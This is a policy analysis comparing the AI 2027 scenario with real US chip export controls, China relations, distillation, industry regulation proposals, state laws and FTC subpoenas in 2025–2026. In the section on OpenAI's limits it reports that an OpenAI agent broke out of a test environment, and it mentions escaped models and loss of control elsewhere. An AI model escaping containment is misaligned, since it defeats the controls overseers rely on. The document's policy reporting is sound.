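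The difference comes largely from competition, which Anthropic faces and OpenBrain hardly does. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with OpenAI, Google or xAI in about six months, so it could punish the company without losing much and had no need to seize anything. Like Aschenbrenner, Hegseth objected to private executives having power over military force, but he bought from a competitor instead of calling for a government project. If one developer pulled far ahead, the Pentagon would lose this option, and officials might act more like those in the scenario.

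The order also treated foreigners differently from the scenario. The clearances in *AI 2027* involve vetting each employee, but the Commerce Department excluded every foreign national at once without vetting anyone. It readmitted them 18 days later, after a change to the model's safeguards that was unrelated to who they were. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, warned that such orders could drive Chinese-born researchers back to China, whereas the company in the scenario loses little by removing people.

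*AI 2027* expects the courts to be too slow or too deferential to matter, which is half right. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast even by the scenario's standards. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon on national security, much as the scenario would have predicted, and its ruling keeps Claude out of military systems.

That ruling could also make the real government more like the fictional one. OpenBrain keeps accepting harsher terms because it needs goodwill, which seemed a weak reason after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. If the September decision survives, a supplier that rejects a term the Pentagon considers essential will risk a supply-chain designation as well as the loss of the contract. That risk would give a company in OpenBrain's position a legal reason to sign.

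## Chip exports, stolen models and relations with China

The Commerce Department wrote general rules for exporting advanced AI models and the chips that train them seventeen months before it restricted Fable 5. The Trump administration abandoned those rules before companies had to comply. It then blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, approved a much better chip, and in November 2026 restricted what Chinese companies could rent abroad. In the scenarios, rivalry with China pushed Washington steadily toward tighter controls.

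### The diffusion rule

The United States already refused to sell China its best AI chips, but Chinese companies could get them through other countries or rent them there. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to close both routes by requiring a license to export the most advanced chips to any country. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen close partners were exempt from licensing. China, Russia and North Korea faced near-certain refusal, and most other countries could buy chips up to a national limit.

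The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit in units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. The bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave each country in the middle group 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H200s, and up to twice that if its government gave security assurances. Data centers the bureau had approved in advance received separate allowances, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

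The bureau also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights) anywhere in the world. It would normally refuse a license if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and its 18 partner countries. Companies from partner countries could store such weights abroad without a license if the facilities met security guidelines.

The threshold for this control could rise as open models improved. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used less computing power than it would take to match the best open model. If someone released an open model as good as most closed ones, only the few closed models trained with more computing power would still need a license. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one, but it also meant that Chinese developers could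 weaken the control by releasing better open models.

Under the diffusion rule, permanent employees of any nationality at American or partner-country companies could work with controlled weights without a license. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 contained no such exception.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Buyers in those countries no longer faced a national limit. The same day, the bureau issued guidance warning companies about using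 Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

The decision also ended the planned controls on Chinese use of data centers in other countries. Warnings were a weak substitute, because renting out chips already abroad generally did not require a license.

The Commerce Department's press release did not repeal the diffusion rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only announcing the start of a longer process. It removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, in November 2026.

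A license requirement for closed weights was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the government restricted Fable 5. The directive went further than that requirement in one respect, because it covered people who used the model over the internet without ever receiving a copy.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fall just below earlier American export limits. In April 2025 the company disclosed that it now needed a license to sell the chip there, and that officials had cited the risk of its use in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials reversed the policy that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued on CNBC in July that such sales would make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August the bureau approved the H20 and AMD's MI308 for sale in China, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

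Trade bargaining also influenced export controls. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security held back export-control actions during tariff talks with China. In July 2025, the bureau dropped a license requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

Chinese companies gained less from the H20 approval than they could have. The Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had made for China. Beijing may have been protecting domestic chipmakers or pressing for better American chips, which it soon got.

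In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government of 25% of the chips' value. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the government collects the money through an import tariff. Nvidia brings the chips from a factory in Taiwan into the United States for a security review, and the government charges the tariff before they go on to China.

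The administration used this detour because Congress has prohibited fees in connection with export licenses and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. It imposed the tariff under a law that lets the president adjust imports to protect national security. But the tariff exempts many, perhaps all, of the chips that stay in the United States, which makes it look like an export fee. Its defenders could answer that Nvidia can avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, which is what an import tariff is supposed to encourage. The research service found no court decisions on what the ban on license fees covers.

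The accompanying regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15. It moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, under several conditions:

- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.
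- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.

The bureau justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The conditions keep American customers ahead of Chinese ones, but the sales narrow that lead, so this reasoning explains the conditions better than the sales. In August 2026 the Wilson Center judged that the administration had not yet made major revisions to Biden's chip controls. Most of their structure was intact, but giving China a legal way to buy Nvidia's second-best chip was a large change.

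The new policy applied only to chips going to China and Macau. Chinese companies' branches elsewhere still faced a presumption of denial, and in May 2026 the bureau confirmed that they needed licenses, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, although in Kuala Lumpur it could rent them from someone else.

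### Renting instead of buying

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to extend export controls to remote use of such chips, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the administration's remote-access rule of November 16 as the first policy response to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect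 access* (2026). *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that he was back in the job by the end of the month and due to testify before Congress.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The stated aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained days earlier that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

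The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a supplier to get a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. If a data center in Malaysia provided 500 H200s to a Chinese company and a linked one in Thailand provided 500 more, each would be below the threshold. But the bureau counts linked centers together, so a supplier that knew of the arrangement would need a license.

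The bureau also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted many American-owned operations. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions."

The threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips. But the rule applies only if the supplier knows who will use the chips, and a Chinese developer that rents through a shell company could keep everyone else in the chain ignorant, at least on paper. The administration has tried to make this harder by requiring overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users.

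### The bills in the defense package

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach three China-focused export measures to the annual defense authorization bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

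The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require chips to be tracked to stop buyers from secretly moving them to China. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplying Chinese chipmakers.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the three bills in their package. The package still had to pass both chambers and reach the president. The Blackwell ban would put into law a limit that the administration already observes. It would not stop sales of the H200, which is one generation older, but it would keep Trump from trading away Blackwell as he did the H200.

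### A race with pauses for trade

In *AI 2027*, the White House tightens chip controls in August 2027 because it fears losing to China. Officials in Washington had the same fear in 2025 and 2026 but disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to deny China chips, while others wanted to sell them so that Chinese developers would keep building on American technology and Huawei would lose customers. Revenue and the trade truce gave the White House further reasons to sell, but neither matters much in the scenario.

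The case for selling AI chips to China assumes that China can soon make adequate chips itself. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is roughly right, an H200 sold to China mostly adds to the computing power Chinese developers have, because Huawei could not have filled the order. Export controls give China a reason to develop its own chips, but Beijing made that a national goal in 2014, before the controls on AI chips.

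Anthropic also cites a study estimating that, if Washington tightens its restrictions, the United States will have roughly 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. For now, Chinese companies can supplement their own chips with American ones bought under license, rented abroad or smuggled in, so what they can train depends heavily on how Washington writes and enforces its controls.

*AI 2027* may still be right about August 2027. The remote-access rule tightens controls, the pending bills would too, and a more frightening model could lead to an end to the sales. But a corporate scandal prompted the November rule. The H200 policy had stayed in place even after Mythos Preview showed, seven months before that rule, what a frontier model could do to computer networks.

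### Has a government stolen a frontier model?

No government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. *AI 2027* dates China's theft of Agent-2 to early 2027, so that forecast isn't due yet. Aschenbrenner warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China by about mid-2026 unless security improved. That date has passed, but the warning is hard to check because it was conditional and concerned research secrets, which an employee can pass on in conversation. A company might not notice a theft, and a government that did might not disclose it, so the lack of a public case is only modest evidence that none has occurred.

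Chip smuggling is better documented than model theft. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

The closest real event to the theft of a model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions and distill American models on a large scale. The company calls this systematic industrial espionage. OpenAI and Google have also condemned it, the White House science office has published a memo about it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

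Distillation copies much less than theft would. Someone with stolen weights has the complete model and can run it the same day. A distiller gets only the model's answers, and still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. It also needs access, so a company can prevent distillation by keeping its model in-house, as OpenBrain kept Agent-2 in the scenario. The scenario's response to theft, military guards in the server room, would not stop a customer from using a false name to distill a model that is on sale.

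The dispute is partly about whether distillation is theft. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and the objection is to distilling someone else's model without permission. Using fraudulent accounts breaks a company's terms of service, but Anthropic also asks Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks are illegal", which suggests that existing law may not clearly prohibit them.

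It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic credits them with world-class talent but argues that they stay close to American developers because of distillation and access to American chips. Its evidence includes a former ByteDance researcher, who said laboratories use distillation to avoid investing in their own data, and an article in Chinese state-owned media that called it a "back door". This evidence is useful because it comes from China, but it doesn't measure how much distillation helps. Most public accusations come from American companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse.

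In *AI 2027* the Chinese state steals the model, whereas the public complaints about distillation are mainly about companies. For the scenarios, this is the most important difference. Anthropic argues that these companies operate under the Communist Party's control, but that does not show that officials ordered the distillation.

### What Chinese overtures achieved

*AI 2027* assumes that Chinese overtures fail because Washington prefers to extend its lead. That assumption has held so far for limits on AI itself. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI, three days after the Trump administration had promised in its Action Plan to resist Chinese influence in international bodies. By December 2026 the two governments had announced no agreement to restrict the development of advanced AI.

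The US and China remained in contact. When Trump left for Asia on November 16, 2026, he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. ABC News described the background as a fragile trade truce. Its report concerned chips and did not mention talks on AI safety.

Chinese diplomacy achieved a lot on chips. Beijing regained access to chip-design software in exchange for rare earth magnets, which Washington needed. Some former American officials objected that the government was trading national security decisions for commercial concessions, which earlier administrations had refused to do. *AI 2027* has no equivalent of the magnets. In that scenario, China is behind and has little to offer, so American officials can ignore it without immediate consequences.

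This bargaining is some evidence that a deal on AI is possible, since the two governments kept talking and adjusted controls that both consider important. But a trade in magnets and software is easy to check, because each side can see whether the goods arrive. An agreement to stop training a dangerous model would require each side to inspect the other's data centers, and their agreements on chips include nothing nearly as intrusive.

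### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* essay, published on May 14, 2026, describes two possible outcomes of the competition with China and attributes the difference to American policy.

In the first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so China doesn't match an American release that year as important as Mythos Preview until 2029 or 2030. The United States and its allies use the time to set rules for AI, and their lead gives them leverage to win China's cooperation on safety. In the second scenario, Washington fails to act or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries because they are cheap.

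The essay assumes that computing power largely decides who leads and that American policy largely decides how much of it China gets. It includes no scenario in which China catches up despite strict controls, through better algorithms or its own chips, or in which the United States keeps a long lead while selling H200s. Leaving these out makes the recommended policy look both necessary and sufficient. Anthropic does address the first possibility elsewhere in the essay, arguing that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power.

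Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It asks the government to restrict Chinese developers' access to chips and models and to promote American AI abroad. It competes with those developers for customers, needs the same kinds of chips, and loses business if they can imitate Claude cheaply. This doesn't make its argument wrong, and Anthropic states its policy goals openly. But its two scenarios argue for a policy, which *AI 2027* did not set out to do.

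The essay's Washington restricts China and helps American companies. Twenty-nine days after publication, the real one used export controls against Anthropic itself.

Anthropic's safety argument is that a close race pushes developers to release models too quickly and makes governments reluctant to regulate them. That is plausible, but the argument also depends on what a government does with a lead. A 12-month lead would give the United States room to pause, but it might not do so. In *AI 2027*, the country is ahead and its officials still decide to press on because they fear losing the advantage.

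Since May, the US government has taken steps from both of Anthropic's scenarios. It restricted the renting of chips abroad, one of the gaps the company wanted closed, but continued to consider licenses to sell H200s to China.

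## Who asked for binding rules, and what Congress, states and regulators did

In *AI 2027*, the companies trailing OpenBrain push for immediate regulation in July 2027 to slow it down, but the president is on OpenBrain's side. Congress issues subpoenas only in October, after a whistleblower goes to the press. In reality, the heads of the leading companies asked for rules themselves in 2026, and the White House resisted.

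### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison reports that the number of signers later reached 1,324. They included senior leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

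The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. One such tool might be a way to check from outside whether a data center is training a model above an agreed size. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to change pace yet.

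Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies wanted outside help. Suppose two developers both want to spend three more months testing. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so neither waits. A law that binds both solves the problem. OpenBrain has no competitor close enough to make such a law attractive, and would mostly lose its lead by accepting one.

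### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published a three-step plan on September 12. He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the plan's direction. Washington was slower to respond, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported three days later that the industry's warnings were meeting "political intransigence".

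There was some movement on the plan. The White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and the September 29 accord promised outside audits without creating legal duties. On November 30 he went further and outlined a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

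1. A company assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
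3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first two would close the gap in Trump's June order, because they cover models a company never releases. They would also give the government a power that neither Biden nor Trump had claimed in his AI order. Amodei wanted officials to use it only through a defined administrative process, without "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He probably chose that wording because his company had lost access to its own best models in one evening that June.

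Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, and *AI 2027* illustrates how much progress that could delay. By June 2027, Agent-3 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress ten times faster than normal, whereas Agent-2 only tripled it. In 90 days, the company would make about 30 months of ordinary progress with Agent-3, but only about nine if it had to use Agent-2. The difference of about 21 months is a good reason to have the rule, but it would also strongly tempt the company to evade it.

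In the scenario, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day and never finishes training it, so there is no obvious date from which to count a deadline. Regulators would have to decide how much a model must improve before it counts as new.

Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version for itself and postponed training its next model from November to January. The difference between 14 days and 90 may reflect how much delay the company thinks it can accept while its competitors are free to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

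### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. As a starting point for shared standards, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

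They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256. Perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse of that product, 256, which is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

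Perplexity, a single number measuring how well a model predicts text, is easier to put in an agreement than a long list of tests. But later training can make a model better at hacking or research while barely changing its perplexity. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.

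Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two executives did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal is much closer to the September accord than to Amodei's law. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might raise antitrust questions, so the companies would probably need the government's approval even for a voluntary version.

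In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. The company says the pause set it back against competitors. That month Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

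### Do the leaders gain from rules?

David Sacks, who had helped persuade Trump to postpone the June order and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which powerful companies shape regulation for their own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for instance, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but all the revenue of a startup that brings in $20 million.

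The objection about small models depends on what Congress counts as a frontier model. A firm that adapts a small model to process invoices isn't training a frontier model in any ordinary sense. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded Biden's reporting threshold. Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

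The waiting period fits poorly with Sacks's theory because it would hurt the leading company most. The leader would have to delay its new model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. A limit on capability would also restrict the leader first. A single company trying to protect a large lead would be unlikely to propose either measure. But several companies of similar strength could benefit from a shared limit, since each could spend less on racing the others.

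A stronger case for capture comes from a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately to lawmakers. Politico published it on October 16, and it was much gentler on developers than Amodei's November outline:

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or organizations they license |
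| When the government can block a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| What it can block | Release or use | Release, internal use and frontier training |
| Who decides | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The government, through an administrative process |
| Waiting period for new models | Not included | Suggested |

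The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

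Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already is. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim did find the bill's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the main bill before Congress.

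Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out ideas too new to put into legislative language, including Amodei's ideas on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill shows lawmakers what it will settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the section on state laws.

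The draft looks more like an attempt to restrain the government than to keep out startups. Fortune (2026) reports that by July, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A company in that position can sincerely want regulation and also want a law that limits what officials can do. Its critics need to show only that the wish to limit officials shaped the text.

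### The fight over state law

While the companies were asking Congress for a national law, states were writing their own laws. Republicans in Congress had tried to prevent this. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

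Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Still, no senator who wanted the moratorium thought it was worth defending in a vote they would lose, and many Republican governors had opposed it.

In late September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which the House's moratorium would have made unenforceable. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state, and give it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

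OpenBrain's researchers work in San Francisco, so under that last duty, a company in its position that had assessed Agent-2 for such risks would have to send California a summary, even if it never released the model or briefed the White House. This gives a government outside Washington a legal route to information that, in *AI 2027*, only a few dozen federal officials have. But a summary can be brief and vague, and a state emergency agency may not know what to do with it.

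Trump tried again to curb state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule based on such an act can override state laws, so he could not cancel them by order. Instead, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI.

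The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. The White House recommended that Congress replace differing state laws with a single national standard, but members of Congress still had to write a bill that could pass.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, licensed outside evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risks. It would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child safety laws in place.

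The bargain was reasonable in principle, since industry would get one set of rules and safety advocates would get federal oversight, but each side had to believe that it couldn't do better by waiting. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, reported that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms and that Republican leaders were also skeptical. Anthropic had told Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

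By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the White House's national standard nor any other law regulating frontier developers. *AI 2027* lists overriding state laws among the favors the White House can do for OpenBrain. Trump wanted to override them for the whole industry, but after more than a year of trying, he had not gotten the measure through Congress, which his own party controlled.

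### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation under existing law about a year after the Action Plan asked it to reconsider cases that might burden AI companies. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

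The commission relied on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, if a company told customers that its agents could not leave a test environment while its engineers were reporting escapes, the commission could call that deception. The commission can compel a company to produce internal records, and its settlements often require years of outside audits, but it cannot license a model or order a company to delay one for being dangerous.

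Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

Anthropic had some reason to be suspicious, since Judge Lin had ruled in August that the administration had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. But the demands to OpenAI and others are evidence that the inquiry was not further punishment of Anthropic. Whatever the motive, the subpoenas could force companies to hand over internal warnings that the September accord leaves with their own boards.

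### Did AI move votes in the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had signaled that they are "unhappy about AI".

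Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups favoring AI safety did well. That record is suggestive, but Democrats won widely that year, so any group that had backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful.

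The evidence best supports the view that AI shaped what candidates talked about but changed few results. That can still affect policy, because the new members have made promises about AI and many of them saw industry money fail to defeat the candidates it targeted. Even before the election, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with the industry's leaders.

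A spokesperson for Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said AI would be a top priority for the new majority. But Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects vetoes and doubts enough Republicans would break with Trump to override him. Parthasarathy thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. The chip bills in the defense package show that some Republicans will restrict the industry when the issue is China.

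### A story without Congress

*AI 2027* leaves most of this out, which makes it much easier to follow and criticize. With one president, one company and one contract, readers can easily see why each decision follows from the last, and those who disagree can say exactly where. Adding Congress, California and the FTC, each able to act or stay passive, would have created eight combinations to consider at every turning point, with little evidence for choosing among them.

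The simplification is also fairly safe for new laws. In *AI 2027*, only three months pass between the trailing companies' request for rules and the leak. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had enacted nothing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written that June, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

But officials can begin investigations under existing laws. In the scenario, nobody outside the executive branch makes OpenBrain explain itself until a whistleblower comes forward. The real FTC was demanding documents a year before the fictional leak, and California was already entitled to risk summaries. A scenario that leaves out these bodies probably makes secrets too easy to keep and a whistleblower too important.

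AI 2027 also leaves out elections. In the story, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027. Real politicians face voters eight months earlier, in the November 2026 midterms. When the fictional president decides what to do about Agent-2 in February 2027, a real president would be dealing with a Congress that had taken office the month before. Its new committee chairs could call OpenBrain's executives to testify without waiting for a leak.

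## How accurate the scenarios were

People have been grading *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* almost since they appeared, mostly on test scores, revenue and computing power. They have paid less attention to the scenarios' assumptions about the US government. The most detailed assessments of *AI 2027* come from people who helped write the scenario or its supporting forecasts.

### The authors' own grades

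Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. If the scenario has a company's revenue doubling in 10 months and the real company takes 20, the pace is 50%. Overall, they found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, and that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

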